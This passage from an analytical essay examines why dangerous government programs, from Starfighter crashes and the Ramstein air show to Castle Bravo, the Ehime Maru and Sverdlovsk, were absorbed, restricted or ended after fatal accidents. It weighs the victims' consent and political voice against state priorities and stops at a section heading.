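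SL-1 personnel had all learned never to raise a control rod more than four inches, but they all told a federal investigator that nobody had explained what would happen if they did, according to Todd Tucker's 2009 article for HistoryNet. Raising the central rod about 20 inches was enough to cause the explosion. These men had volunteered for military service, but it is hard to say that they had accepted a danger nobody had explained to them.

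Idaho National Laboratory's history, *Proving the Principle*, finds that the SL-1 explosion had "no apparent impact" on the Army's plans for small reactors. The Army shut down a reactor in Greenland while it reviewed the control rods and procedures, and within about a month it had a new mobile reactor on its way to Idaho for testing. This contradicts Tucker, who writes that the explosion ended the Army's program. His account would make SL-1 another counterexample to the strong version of premise 3.

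The accident ended SL-1, but the wider program lasted another four years. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* attributes the program's cancellation in 1965 to the Vietnam War, which forced the Army to choose power plants that were cheaper to build. This account is more convincing because it names the reactors that kept running and the budget decision that stopped them.

### What else could have saved these programs

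The number of deaths clearly didn't decide whether these programs survived. Apollo 1 killed three people and each shuttle accident killed seven, which fits the idea that a country can overlook an accident if few people die. But the submarine force survived an accident that killed 129, and the airship program survived one that killed 73, then ended after one that killed two.

Secrecy might also protect a program by hiding facts that would make people angry. Most of the Thresher inquiry took place behind closed doors, and its evidence filled twelve secret volumes, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*. The Navy released most of that evidence only after a lawsuit filed in 2019 forced it to. Americans knew in 1963 that 129 men had died, but they could not easily judge whether the Navy had been careless. Secrecy may have helped the Navy, but a program could survive without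 it, since the shuttle program continued after witnesses publicly described NASA's failures in the Challenger accident.

A fixable cause is a better candidate for explaining why programs survive, but it doesn't fit every case. If investigators can find the fault and engineers can repair it, the next flight looks safer than the last. NASA redesigned its spacecraft after all three of its accidents, and the Navy set up the SUBSAFE program to make its submarines safer. The Navy gave up rigid airships after losing the Macon, although that cause looked fixable too, because the Navy had already planned to reinforce the fin that broke. By then it had lost three of its four rigid airships, so officials could reasonably have doubted that one more repair would be enough. Public support for the shuttle didn't require much confidence in a fix. After each of the shuttle's two accidents, only 38 percent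 of the public had a great deal of confidence that NASA could prevent another, about half the share who wanted the program to continue.

The remaining explanations fit these cases best. They are state priority, meaning the government wanted what the program produced, and the lack of a substitute, meaning nothing else could produce it. In 1963 no other vessel could do the work of a nuclear submarine, and in 2003 no other vehicle was suited to finishing the space station. Airplanes, by contrast, were taking over the airship's work, and the Army could run its radar stations on diesel.

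The two usually go together, but they are partly separate in human spaceflight. Resources argues that robots were becoming a close substitute for astronauts in exploring space. The United States kept sending people anyway, which suggests it valued human spaceflight for more than the science.

Apollo is the clearest case of a government priority that did not depend on public enthusiasm. *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions of US Human Spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) found that throughout the 1960s most Americans did not think Apollo was worth its cost, except in one poll around the time of the first Moon landing. Even if the public forgave the Apollo 1 deaths because the astronauts had volunteered, most people had not thought the program was worth the money to begin with, and the government went to the Moon anyway.

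The Soviet Union needed public approval even less. One cosmonaut died when Soyuz 1 crashed in 1967, and three died in 1971 when their spacecraft lost pressure on the way home. In Live Science's *How many people have died in space?*, a NASA safety official says that the people who decided to launch Soyuz 1 knew it wasn't ready, but that the flight had to coincide with a political event. Soyuz continued to fly after both accidents.

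## Military aircraft that killed civilians

Military flying tests premise 3 more directly than the accidents that killed only crews do. Most crashes kill only the people aboard, but some also kill people on the ground, so the same country can lose volunteers and civilians in much the same kind of flying. West Germany is the most useful case because it lost more than a hundred fighter pilots over three decades, and then two crashes there in 1988 killed dozens of civilians.

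| Accident | Deaths | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| West German Starfighter jets, from 1961 | 116 pilots over 30 years | Absorbed |
| Frankfurt air show, 1983 | 6 people on a nearby road | Absorbed |
| Ramstein air show, 1988 | 67 people on the ground and 3 pilots | Restricted: a ban on military aerobatics |
| Remscheid, 1988 | 6 residents and the pilot | Restricted: a 1,000-foot floor for jets from 1990 |
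| Washington, 2025 | 64 people on an airliner and 3 soldiers | Restricted near the airport, otherwise absorbed so far |
| Dhaka, 2025 | 36 people at a school and the pilot | Absorbed so far |

### The Starfighter pilots

The F-104 Starfighter was a very fast American-designed jet that the Luftwaffe, the West German air force, used for low-level attack. According to a history from Spangdahlem Air Base, an American base in Germany, the jet was dangerous because it had to land at high speed and small errors near the ground were often fatal. German pilots also learned to fly it in a place with almost 300 days of sunshine a year, then had to fly it in German weather. By mid-1966, 61 of the jets had crashed and 35 pilots had died.

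These deaths caused a political crisis. The Luftwaffe lost 26 Starfighters in 1965 alone, according to Time's *West Germany*. The West German parliament, the Bundestag, took up the problem at the end of March 1966, according to Das Parlament. That August the head of the Luftwaffe, General Werner Panitzki, lost his post over an interview in which he said that the government had bought the jet for political reasons.

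Michel, who wrote about the Starfighter for an American military community newspaper in Germany, says that his successor, Johannes Steinhoff, grounded at least part of the fleet to fit a new ejection seat. The crashes continued at 15 to 20 a year from 1968 to 1972 and about 10 a year after that. The list *GAF crashes* records 116 pilots killed, eight of them from the US Air Force, and 171 who ejected safely. In *GAF fate*, Peitzmeier puts the losses at one aircraft for every 6,630 flying hours and calls this normal by international standards.

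The Luftwaffe kept flying the Starfighter despite the accidents, but the crisis shows that volunteers' deaths can do political damage. Much of the anger concerned the purchase and management of the aircraft. That fits the distinction between accepting a hazard and excusing negligence, since a pilot can accept the dangers of a fast jet without excusing politicians who may have chosen the wrong one. It is less clear why the anger faded. Steinhoff's changes probably restored some confidence, but the Luftwaffe was still losing more than half as many Starfighters a year as in 1965.

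### The Ramstein air show

On 28 August 1988 more than 300,000 people attended the annual air show at Ramstein, a US Air Force base in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The last act was the Frecce Tricolori, the Italian air force's display team. According to the Bundestag inquiry's report, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses als 1. Untersuchungsausschuß* (1989), nine jets in two groups were drawing a heart in the sky, and a tenth was supposed to fly through it just after the groups had crossed at the bottom. The tenth pilot arrived about four seconds early and too low, and hit two of the others. His burning jet crashed into the crowd, killing 31 people at once, and 36 more died later of their injuries. The pilots of all three jets also died.

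The defense minister, Rupert Scholz, cancelled a Luftwaffe show that evening. The next day he announced a permanent ban on aerobatics at military air shows in West Germany, including aerobatics by allied air forces. He also suspended every show with military flying until officials found a safer way to show the public what the air forces could do. Members of the Green Party still demanded his resignation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Bans Military Air Shows*.

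State politicians wanted to go further. The parliament of Rhineland-Palatinate called for an end to all air shows, civil or military, whose displays could endanger spectators or people living nearby. In North Rhine-Westphalia the two largest parties jointly proposed a permanent ban on aerobatic and formation displays. In February 1989 the US Air Force cancelled all its West German shows for that year, the Los Angeles Times reported.

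The Luftwaffe held an air show at Nörvenich on the day of the Ramstein accident. The show had no accident, but its organizers knew what had happened at Ramstein and still partied into the night. Amid public outrage, the general responsible asked to retire early, and the commander of the local wing gave up his post.

Opposition to air shows soon weakened. Bulau (2008) recalls in *Air Show Disaster* that the Bundestag was at first united against holding any more. Then Bernhard Wilz, a Christian Democrat who had helped write the inquiry's majority report, argued that taxpayers had a right to see their armed forces. The newspaper taz noted in a headline that the military valued the shows as advertising. On 1 July 1993, 24 military aircraft from six countries flew over Ramstein in formations of four, and Germany has held many air shows since. A formation flight is much less risky than jets crossing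 in front of a crowd, so the outcome still counts as a restriction, but the suspension of military flying at shows lasted less than five years.

American display teams had kept flying despite many deaths among their members. Time's *West Germany Hellfire from The Heavens* reported that crashes had killed 22 members of the Navy's Blue Angels since 1946 and 19 of the Air Force's Thunderbirds since 1953. No spectator had died in an accident involving an American military team since World War II. "We have crashes in training every day," said Frank Carlucci, the US secretary of defense, who doubted that the risk was too high.

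Military aerobatics in the United States continued despite the deaths of 41 team members, while West Germany banned them within a day of the Ramstein accident, which killed mostly spectators. This contrast is probably the best evidence from military flying for the consent explanation. Italy also limited its team to simple flyovers at military functions, although none of the dead spectators was Italian, so national loyalty can't explain the whole reaction. But the American deaths came a few at a time over four decades, while the Ramstein accident killed 70 people.

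An earlier crash suggests that bystander deaths alone were not enough to stop such displays, and that the number of deaths mattered a good deal. In May 1983 a Canadian Starfighter taking part in an air show near Frankfurt crashed on a nearby road and killed six people, all of them bystanders. The pilot survived. The Ramstein show still went on, and the Italians were flying low over its crowd five years later.

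### Whether the spectators were bystanders

The spectators at Ramstein had chosen to come and could easily have stayed at home, so they met two of the conditions for valid consent, freedom to refuse and a tolerable alternative. Perrow would probably class them as second-party victims, like passengers. They are much less likely to have known the odds. According to Bulau, many did not even know that the Italian team would perform. Churches, peace activists and the state's Social Democrats had warned that the maneuver was dangerous, but an ordinary visitor could reasonably have assumed that the organizers had made the show safe for the crowd. Those killed on the ground were not all visitors, since one was the pilot of an American medical helicopter that was standing by for emergencies.

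The government banned aerobatics one day after the Ramstein crash but took almost two years after Remscheid to raise the minimum height for jets. If the reaction depended mainly on consent, the response to Remscheid should have been quicker and harsher, because its residents had accepted even less risk than the spectators at Ramstein. The Ramstein crash killed about ten times as many people, which may explain part of the difference. The government could also give up stunt flying without weakening the country's defenses.

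### Remscheid and the limits on low flying

NATO planned to use aircraft to offset the Warsaw Pact's advantage in tanks, and those aircraft would have to fly low to avoid radar and missiles. Pilots therefore practiced flying as low as 250 feet over West German countryside and towns.

Many West Germans objected to low-level military flying long before the Remscheid crash. According to Time, 20 F-16 fighters had crashed in West Germany in seven years, one of them about ten seconds' flying time from a nuclear reactor. Demonstrators had protested against the Ramstein show for three years because they saw it as a symbol of low-level flying, and they marched outside the base the day before the disaster. Wenger wrote in Middle East Report that the press and many citizens immediately connected the disaster with low-level training, although the Italians had been performing stunts. In 1988 Scholz agreed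 to cut low flying from 68,000 hours a year to 66,000.

The Remscheid crash in December left about 90 people homeless. Marchers two days later linked it to Ramstein in their slogan and asked "who protects us against our protectors?", the Los Angeles Times reported. The allies suspended low flying only until the new year. On 29 September 1989 Scholz's successor, Gerhard Stoltenberg, presented the Bundestag with a package of limits negotiated with the allies, according to Hansard (1989), the record of the British parliament. The taz reported that the package would cut flying by only 2,000 hours, and that Social Democrats and Greens called it a farce.

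The larger restriction, the 1,000-foot floor, came in September 1990. According to *Abschaffung der Tiefflüge*, a motion by Green members of the Bundestag (Nachtwei, Beer and colleagues, 1995), it came with a speed limit of 420 knots (780 kilometers an hour) and several exceptions. One German squadron assigned to a NATO mobile force could fly up to 700 hours a year below the floor, and pilots in a NATO leadership program could fly up to 800. Exercises and test flights had separate allowances. The floor has lasted longer than the suspension of air shows. *Der militärische Flugbetrieb*, a brochure from the German armed forces (Bundeswehr) that includes figures for 2019, still gives 1,000 feet as the normal minimum, with flights down to 500 feet possible on request.

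The government had responded very differently to the deaths of Starfighter pilots. The measures in Draeger's *Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses (5. Ausschuß) über die Beratungen zum Waffensystem „Starfighter“*, the Bundestag defense committee's report on the jet, included more staff and more flying hours. More practice makes a pilot less likely to make a fatal mistake, but it also means more jets flying over people's homes. Even if nobody thought about consent, what counts as a safety measure can therefore depend on whether the victims are pilots or bystanders.

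### What else changed in West Germany

By September 1990 the Berlin Wall had been open for ten months and German reunification was weeks away. A year earlier, the defense ministry had insisted that air forces must train in German airspace to practice in the weather and over the terrain in which they would fight. The fading threat from the east explains better than any new disaster why the government then moved from Stoltenberg's modest package to a general minimum altitude.

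The number of low-level flying hours fell steeply too. Nachtwei and colleagues give these figures for the whole of Germany, from the defense ministry:

| Forces | Hours in 1990 | Hours in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| East German and Soviet (later Russian) | about 40,000 | about 5,000 |
| Western allies | about 28,100 | about 9,500 |
| Bundeswehr | 13,500 | 6,800 |
| Total | about 81,600 | about 21,300 |

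According to the motion, flying hours would fall further to about 16,000 in 1995, and the departure of foreign forces accounted for 90 percent of the drop since 1990. That share includes the East German air force, which wasn't foreign but disappeared for the same reason. The protests in Remscheid played no part in the withdrawal of Russian jets.

Public pressure may have had more effect before 1990. West German and allied forces together flew 41,600 low-level hours that year, compared with the 66,000 that Scholz had planned for in 1988. If the two figures measure the same thing, which isn't certain, low flying in the west had fallen by more than a third before most of the allied units left. The fall of the Berlin Wall during those two years may also explain some of the drop.

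Many of the jets were foreign, so their flights raised a dispute about sovereignty. An agreement in force since 1963 gave American forces the right to hold air exercises needed for defense, and Scholz seemed to challenge it when he applied his ban to the allies. His ministry was unsure of its powers. After the Ramstein crash, its spokesman first denied that German authorities could decide on allied air shows, and the ministry corrected him the same day. West Germans who resented these limits on their country's authority had a reason to oppose the flights regardless of who was killed. Most of the Starfighter pilots, by contrast, flew for West Germany's own air force.

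Noise was also a grievance, and it affected far more people than crashes did, so some of the pressure for the 1990 floor could have existed without any deaths. The Bundeswehr received 495 written complaints about military flying in 1994 and 10,152 in 2019, although by its own account military flying had fallen by 90 percent in 25 years. The Bundeswehr suggests that people are now more easily startled because they are no longer used to low jets, which fits Slovic's view that familiar hazards cause less alarm.

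The objection that protests already existed is weaker, at least for air shows. Before Ramstein, it was mainly peace groups, churches and left-wing parties that opposed the shows. Afterwards a Christian Democratic minister imposed the ban, and both main parties in North Rhine-Westphalia wanted to make it permanent. The deaths apparently won support for a ban from people whom three years of demonstrations had not persuaded.

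Some of the flights moved abroad, which is the best reason to doubt that consent drove the limits on low flying. Wenger reports that the US Air Force planned to do more of its training in Turkey, and that the Pentagon would make more use of ranges in Labrador, Portugal, Spain and Sardinia. By 1995 the Bundeswehr did about half its low flying abroad or over the sea, and at some foreign training centers its pilots could go as low as 30 meters. Nachtwei and colleagues objected that the flights now burdened groups with little political influence, such as the Innu people of Labrador and Quebec. Labrador is very thinly populated, so the move probably made it less likely that a crash would kill someone on the ground. But the motion doesn't suggest that anyone had asked for the consent of the Innu, who, unlike the residents of Remscheid, could not vote in German elections.

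### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died, including the three soldiers in the helicopter. It was the deadliest plane crash on American soil since 2001, according to *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026).

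The airline's passengers were second-party victims of air travel but bystanders to the Army's training. They had accepted the ordinary risks of an airliner, though not always freely. Salina Post's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) describes Asra Hussain, who was terrified of flying but had to fly for work. Her husband, Hamaad Raza, used to reassure her that she would be safe. After her death, he learned that federal investigators had been recommending better locator equipment for decades.

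This equipment, called ADS-B, has two parts. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position every second, and ADS-B In shows pilots where other aircraft are. The law already requires ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace, but not ADS-B In. A 2018 agreement, which Congress later wrote into law, exempts certain military aircraft from broadcasting because anyone with a tracking app could follow them. The Black Hawk was not broadcasting, partly because its equipment had failed and partly because its crew had permission to fly without it, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

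The Federal Aviation Administration quickly restricted helicopter routes near the airport. It has since taken steps to keep helicopters and airliners out of the same airspace there, and it no longer lets controllers rely only on pilots to see and avoid each other. Congress has been much slower to change the law. The Senate passed a bill that would require ADS-B In and allow exemptions from broadcasting only for sensitive government missions. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure. The House then passed its own bill, with broader military exemptions.

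The Army's investigation, published in October 2026, found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". It recommended that Army aircraft broadcast their position around Washington and near the busiest commercial airports, and that crews flying over cities carry receivers. The Army says it is carrying out the recommendations and has inspected all 3,585 of its helicopters to check that their settings allow broadcasting.

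On 17 November 2026 Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced that Congress had agreed to require locator equipment in civilian aircraft. The military provisions were still under negotiation (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). Two days later Senator Jerry Moran said he would not be surprised if the bill slipped into 2027 (Daleo, 2026, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends, lawmakers will have to start again. Of the 50 safety recommendations investigators made after the collision, 47 were still open.

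As in West Germany, the government acted quickly on a restriction that barely affected the military and slowly on one that the military resisted. Almost two years after the collision, the Army was still training and the military's exemption was still law, although 64 of the dead had no part in the Army's flights. The priority the state gave to military flying seems to explain this better than consent does.

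The victims' families are a large part of why the issue still gets attention. They circulated the Army's report before the Army published it, and they organized the demonstration at the Capitol, with 67 empty chairs, where the senators announced their deal. Bystanders' deaths may threaten a military program partly because the bereaved don't depend on the military and can campaign against it freely, which a pilot's family may find harder.

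### The school in Dhaka

On 21 July 2025 a Bangladesh Air Force F-7, a Chinese-built fighter, took off from a base in Dhaka and within minutes crashed into the Milestone School and College during classes. The pilot was on his first solo flight. *Bangladesh* (Silk, 2025) at first reported 27 deaths, 25 of them children. According to Wikipedia's *2025 Dhaka Chengdu J-7 crash*, the toll eventually reached 37, including the pilot and 28 students.

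Students protested the next day. eNCA's *Bangladesh seethes as toll from jet crash at school hits 31* reported that some accused the government of hiding the true death toll, and others stormed the national secretariat, where police used batons and stun grenades. The students also wanted compensation for the families, the retirement of outdated aircraft, and changes to how and where the air force trained. A government spokesman called their demands legitimate. The government removed its education secretary that day because the protesters had demanded his resignation over his handling of the crisis.

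The military first blamed a mechanical failure, but in November 2025 the official inquiry blamed pilot error. The inquiry also found that the school building had one central staircase instead of the required three, which had probably raised the death toll. One of its 33 recommendations was that the air force move all initial flight training out of Dhaka. The head of the air force had defended having a strong base in the capital as essential to national security.

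Wikipedia's account records no change to training flights beyond the recommendation, so the outcome is "absorbed" for now. It would become "restricted" if the air force moved beginners' training elsewhere. The findings fit Perrow's point about blame, because they fault the pilot's mistake and the school's design and largely leave out the aircraft and the base. A Bangladeshi journalist attributed the continued use of the F-7 to economic necessity and the slow purchase of modern aircraft.

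This was the country's sixth F-7 crash since one in Dhaka killed its pilot in 1998. The air force kept flying the type after that pilot's death, and it has not yet grounded it after the deaths of 28 students. Premise 2 looks plausible in Dhaka, because the school crash drew a stronger public reaction than pilots' deaths had, with crowds storming a ministry. Premise 3 does not, because the public's anger has so far led to an education official losing his job but has not moved the training flights.

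## Tests, rockets and submarines that harmed outsiders

The students in Dhaka knew which aircraft had hit the school, and they could march on a ministry the next day. People harmed by secret or distant programs often can neither identify the cause nor confront those responsible. Lack of consent may therefore have political effect only where the victims, or someone acting for them, have "voice", meaning the ability to learn what caused the harm and impose consequences on the program. West Germans had plenty of voice after the Remscheid crash, since they could protest, vote and read about it in a free press.

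To judge whether victims had a voice, we have to use facts that don't depend on whether the program changed, such as whether the victims had a government of their own, courts that would hear them and newspapers free to print the cause. If we decide that they had a voice because the program changed, the argument is circular. Four accidents differ widely on these points. Japan's government spoke for the victims in two of them, and an authoritarian government controlled the evidence in the other two.

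### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed at the time as a United Nations trust territory. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the planners expected about 6 megatons and got 15, roughly 1,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The fireball sucked up about ten million tons of coral, which fell as radioactive debris on inhabited atolls. The planners had not evacuated the people living there beforehand because a 1952 test had produced little fallout.

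Most of the islanders in the fallout's path waited two or three days for evacuation. The UN human rights office's report *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024) describes children playing in the debris as if it were snow. American officials never evacuated one atoll, Ailuk, because they judged the effort too great for the risk.

The debris also fell on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23. The boat was 14 miles outside the "Danger Area" that the US Navy had declared to keep out spies, not to protect anyone's health. The National Security Archive gives the crew's radiation exposure as 290 roentgens, about 74 times the limit of 3.9 for staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb program.

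Neither the islanders nor the fishermen had agreed to the risk. Bravo is a rare case in which the same explosion harmed two groups of bystanders, and only the fishermen had an independent government to speak for them.

### What Japan could do for the fishermen

The test was secret until the Lucky Dragon reached port on 14 March with a sick crew. Japanese doctors reported publicly on the men's condition, and the Japanese government was soon discussing compensation with Washington.

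The American embassy first suggested $150,000 in compensation. Japan's Foreign Office replied that the damage came to slightly over $7 million, of which about $800,000 was direct and the rest was mostly lost profits, lower fish prices and government spending. Drumright's 1954 State Department memorandum, *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident*, gives these figures and records that the American ambassador, John Allison, considered the problem "primarily political and not legal".

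One of the crew, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The National Security Archive calls radiation a possible aggravating factor in his liver disease, while Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, consider it certain that radiation played a role. In January 1955, ten months after the test, the United States paid Japan $2 million.

In little more than a year, 32.59 million people in Japan, more than a third of the population, signed a petition against nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *History of Hiroshima* traces the petition's roots to earlier campaigns under the American occupation, disputing the popular story that a group of housewives in Tokyo's Suginami ward started it. If that account is right, the fishermen benefited from a movement that already existed.

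Many of the signers also had reason to worry about themselves. Part of the Lucky Dragon's catch had already left the boat when scientists began checking tuna for radiation. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told Distillations, a history of science magazine, that Bravo made people realize contamination could reach them through food, water and air. Their response fits Slovic's idea of signal value at least as well as it fits sympathy for men who had not consented.

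### What the islanders could do

On 20 April 1954 Marshallese leaders completed a petition to the United Nations. Eleven members of a committee of the Marshallese Congress and 100 other citizens signed it. They said collecting more signatures would take about three months because someone would have to sail around all the islands. The petition, preserved in the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954), is polite. The signers praised the American administration, then asked for the tests to stop. If that was impossible, they asked for evacuation before each explosion, safety instruction and fair payment for lost land.

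Britain, France and Belgium answered with their own resolution in the Trusteeship Council, the UN body responsible for such territories. It recommended that the United States continue testing if it judged this necessary for world peace and security, and passed by nine votes to three (Press, *U.N. Approves U.S. Tests*, 1954). The United States had already carried out another test while the petition was pending.

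India tried to help by proposing that the International Court of Justice give an opinion on whether the tests were legal and that the United States stop testing in the meantime. Only India and Syria supported the main parts of the proposal. American diplomats prepared for India to try again that autumn. The U.S. Department of State's *India's Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion* contains their instructions. They were to maintain publicly that the tests were clearly legal, but the department privately admitted that it couldn't predict how the court would rule, and it wanted to keep the question out of court.

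The islanders repeated their petition in 1956. The United States replied that it could not yet stop testing, and conducted 49 more tests in the islands, according to OHCHR. Dwight Heine, the school superintendent who had helped write the first petition and spoken for it in New York, temporarily lost his post, reportedly in retaliation. In 1957 American officials declared the contaminated atoll of Rongelap safe and sent its people home. They noted that this would "afford most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". The residents left again in 1985 because they feared the radiation.

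The islanders knew what had harmed them, but they lacked a government that could press their case, because the government responsible for their welfare was also testing the bombs. The payments to the people of Rongelap and to the fishermen show part of the difference this made.

| | People of Rongelap | Lucky Dragon crew |
|---|---|---|
| Government responsible for them | United States | Japan |
| First American compensation for Bravo | Authorized in 1964 | Paid in January 1955 |
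| Average payment per person | About $11,000 | About $5,500 |

The last row is surprising because the islanders waited about nine years longer than the boat's crew but eventually received about twice as much each. Japan had obtained far more in total, $2 million, but its cabinet set aside three-quarters of that for the tuna industry and gave only $151,000 to the boat's owner and crew. The industry had strong reasons to complain, since the United States had enlarged the danger zone to 570,000 square miles of ocean after the accident. A government that negotiates for victims may also represent other groups, and may obtain more for them.

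The victims' government may also sign away their rights. The settlement, which McCool reproduces in *Compensation to the Japanese Government*, describes the money as a gift made without reference to legal liability, and Japan accepted it as full settlement of every claim by its citizens over the 1954 tests. Two weeks earlier, the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo (1954) had reported that Japan's Foreign Office thought the United States was legally liable but did not want to press the point.

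According to the Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*, the Marshall Islands appears to have taken over its citizens' claims against the United States once it had its own government. Lawyers call this "espousal." Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided $150 million, by far its largest single payment, and the islanders gave up their lawsuits in American courts.

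The money soon ran short. A tribunal created under the agreement has assessed damages at more than $2.3 billion, and OHCHR reports that no claimant has been paid in full. By the end of 2004, more than 40 percent of the people with personal injury awards had died before receiving the full amount. The islanders asked Congress for more in 2000, and Congress has not acted on the request. Isla Public Media's *Marshalls remembers nuclear victims 80 years after first tests* (2026) reports that President Hilda Heine spoke at the annual day of remembrance in March 2026. The islands had no president to speak for them during the tests, which ended in 1958.

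### From Bravo to the 1963 test ban

Outrage over Bravo had little immediate effect on testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's senior military officers, quickly rejected a moratorium. President Eisenhower found the idea more tempting, and told his advisers in May 1954, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." But he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission. From 1953 to 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together exploded 231 bombs in the atmosphere.

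The three countries began a moratorium in late 1958. The Soviet Union broke it in September 1961, and the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons over the next year or so. On 5 August 1963, all three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which they carried out routinely.

On the scheme of absorbed, restricted and ended, the program absorbed Bravo at first and was restricted by treaty nine years later. Burr and Montford show that the negotiators had wanted to ban underground tests as well, but settled for a limited treaty because they could not agree on inspections to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The result looks designed for bystanders because it prohibited the tests that spread the most fallout and left the weapons program otherwise intact.

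The governments also had motives unrelated to fallout. President Kennedy wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, worried about West Germany. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both sides. Fallout kept the subject under discussion for years and gave politicians a popular reason to negotiate, but fallout alone would probably not have produced the treaty.

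By 1963, strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, had entered the food supply in many countries, so millions of voters now had a personal interest in stopping the tests. A study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Hardly anyone could know which cancers fallout had caused, but people could still fear becoming victims.

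### The Ehime Maru

On 9 February 2001 the American submarine USS Greeneville surfaced at high speed off Hawaii and struck the Ehime Maru, a ship on which Japanese high school students trained in fishing and marine engineering. The ship sank within minutes. Nine of the 35 people aboard died, including four students.

The Greeneville was carrying 16 civilian guests on a demonstration cruise. Marine Link's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Collision* (2005) explains that the trip was part of the Navy's Distinguished Visitors Program, which builds support for the service among influential people. The emergency surfacing was part of the demonstration, and three guests were at the controls under the crew's supervision.

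Investigators disagreed about how much the guests mattered. The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral Charles Griffiths, testified that the three at the controls had "zero impact on the collision", according to Marine Link's *Navy Investigator* (2001). NTSB's *Collision between the U.S. Navy Submarine USS Greeneville and Japanese Motor Vessel* attributes the collision to poor communication among the senior crew, an inadequate search for nearby ships and the captain's decision to surface. It lists the crew's failure to keep the guests from getting in the way as a contributing cause. These findings can both be right, because a guest can follow instructions at the controls while 15 others distract the crew.

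Japan's government and the families could easily learn what had happened, and both could make demands on an important ally. President George W. Bush apologized. The Navy invited a Japanese admiral to sit with its court of inquiry as a nonvoting adviser. It then spent around $60 million moving the wreck from about 2,000 feet of water to a shallower site, where divers recovered eight of the nine bodies. It also paid compensation to the families and to Ehime Prefecture, which owned the ship.

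The captain, Commander Scott Waddle, lost his command. An admiral reprimanded him for dereliction of duty, and he retired that autumn. He kept his rank and pension and never faced a court-martial, which angered some of the families. The families had enough influence to obtain an apology and the return of most of the bodies, but not to decide his punishment.

Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, imposed a moratorium on civilians operating military equipment where this could create a safety hazard. This restricted a publicity practice that had no military purpose. The Navy kept its visitor program and continued its submarine operations, and the Greeneville was sailing again within months. NASA had made a similar choice after Challenger, when it shelved flights for private citizens but kept the shuttle.

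Few people demanded that the Navy give up submarines, so we can't tell whether a stronger campaign would have succeeded. Investigators faulted the crew's conduct, which probably also helped the program, as Perrow would have predicted.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the cause would have exposed an illegal program.

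Officials blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because people do catch anthrax from infected animals. According to Dawn, the military did not warn the city's civilian authorities. It told hospitals only to expect an infectious disease, and local doctors had to identify it themselves. Grieving families had no reason to be angry at the laboratory.

American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, and Washington publicly questioned the Soviet account in 1980. But it was concerned mainly with the treaty and couldn't prove its case. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who reviewed the intelligence, initially doubted the agencies' suspicions. The National Security Archive records that he distrusted the secondhand reports from Soviet doctors. He also gave weight to the account of a Russian-speaking American professor who had been living in the city at the time and had noticed nothing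 unusual.

Proof came only as the Soviet state collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, acknowledged the military leak in 1992 as president of Russia. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) described autopsy evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores rather than eaten them. Meselson and his colleagues went to the city, interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Farm animals had died farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak.

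The program had continued all this time. According to Ken Alibek, one of its former deputy directors, it moved large-scale anthrax production to Kazakhstan in the 1980s and kept expanding. Yeltsin ordered the program to end in 1992, under pressure from Britain and the United States and after a defector had revealed much of it. That year Russia also promised better pensions to the victims' families, 13 years after the deaths and only once the state had admitted responsibility. The timing of the pension promise supports the idea about voice, but the program's end supports it less well because the families had little to do with it.

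### Xichang

On 15 February 1996 a new Chinese rocket, the Long March 3B, veered off course just after launch from Xichang in southwestern China and crashed near a village about 22 seconds later. China reported six deaths and 57 injuries, while some foreign estimates run into the hundreds, and no independent investigator has been able to settle the number. The rocket flew again in August 1997. The United States took a close interest in the accident because the rocket was carrying an American-built satellite, and it worried that the satellite's manufacturer had helped Chinese engineers improve their rockets, and perhaps their missiles, while reviewing the crash. Congress responded to that concern, rather than to the villagers' deaths, by tightening controls on satellite exports, which hurt the Chinese launch business.

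### Voice compared with consent

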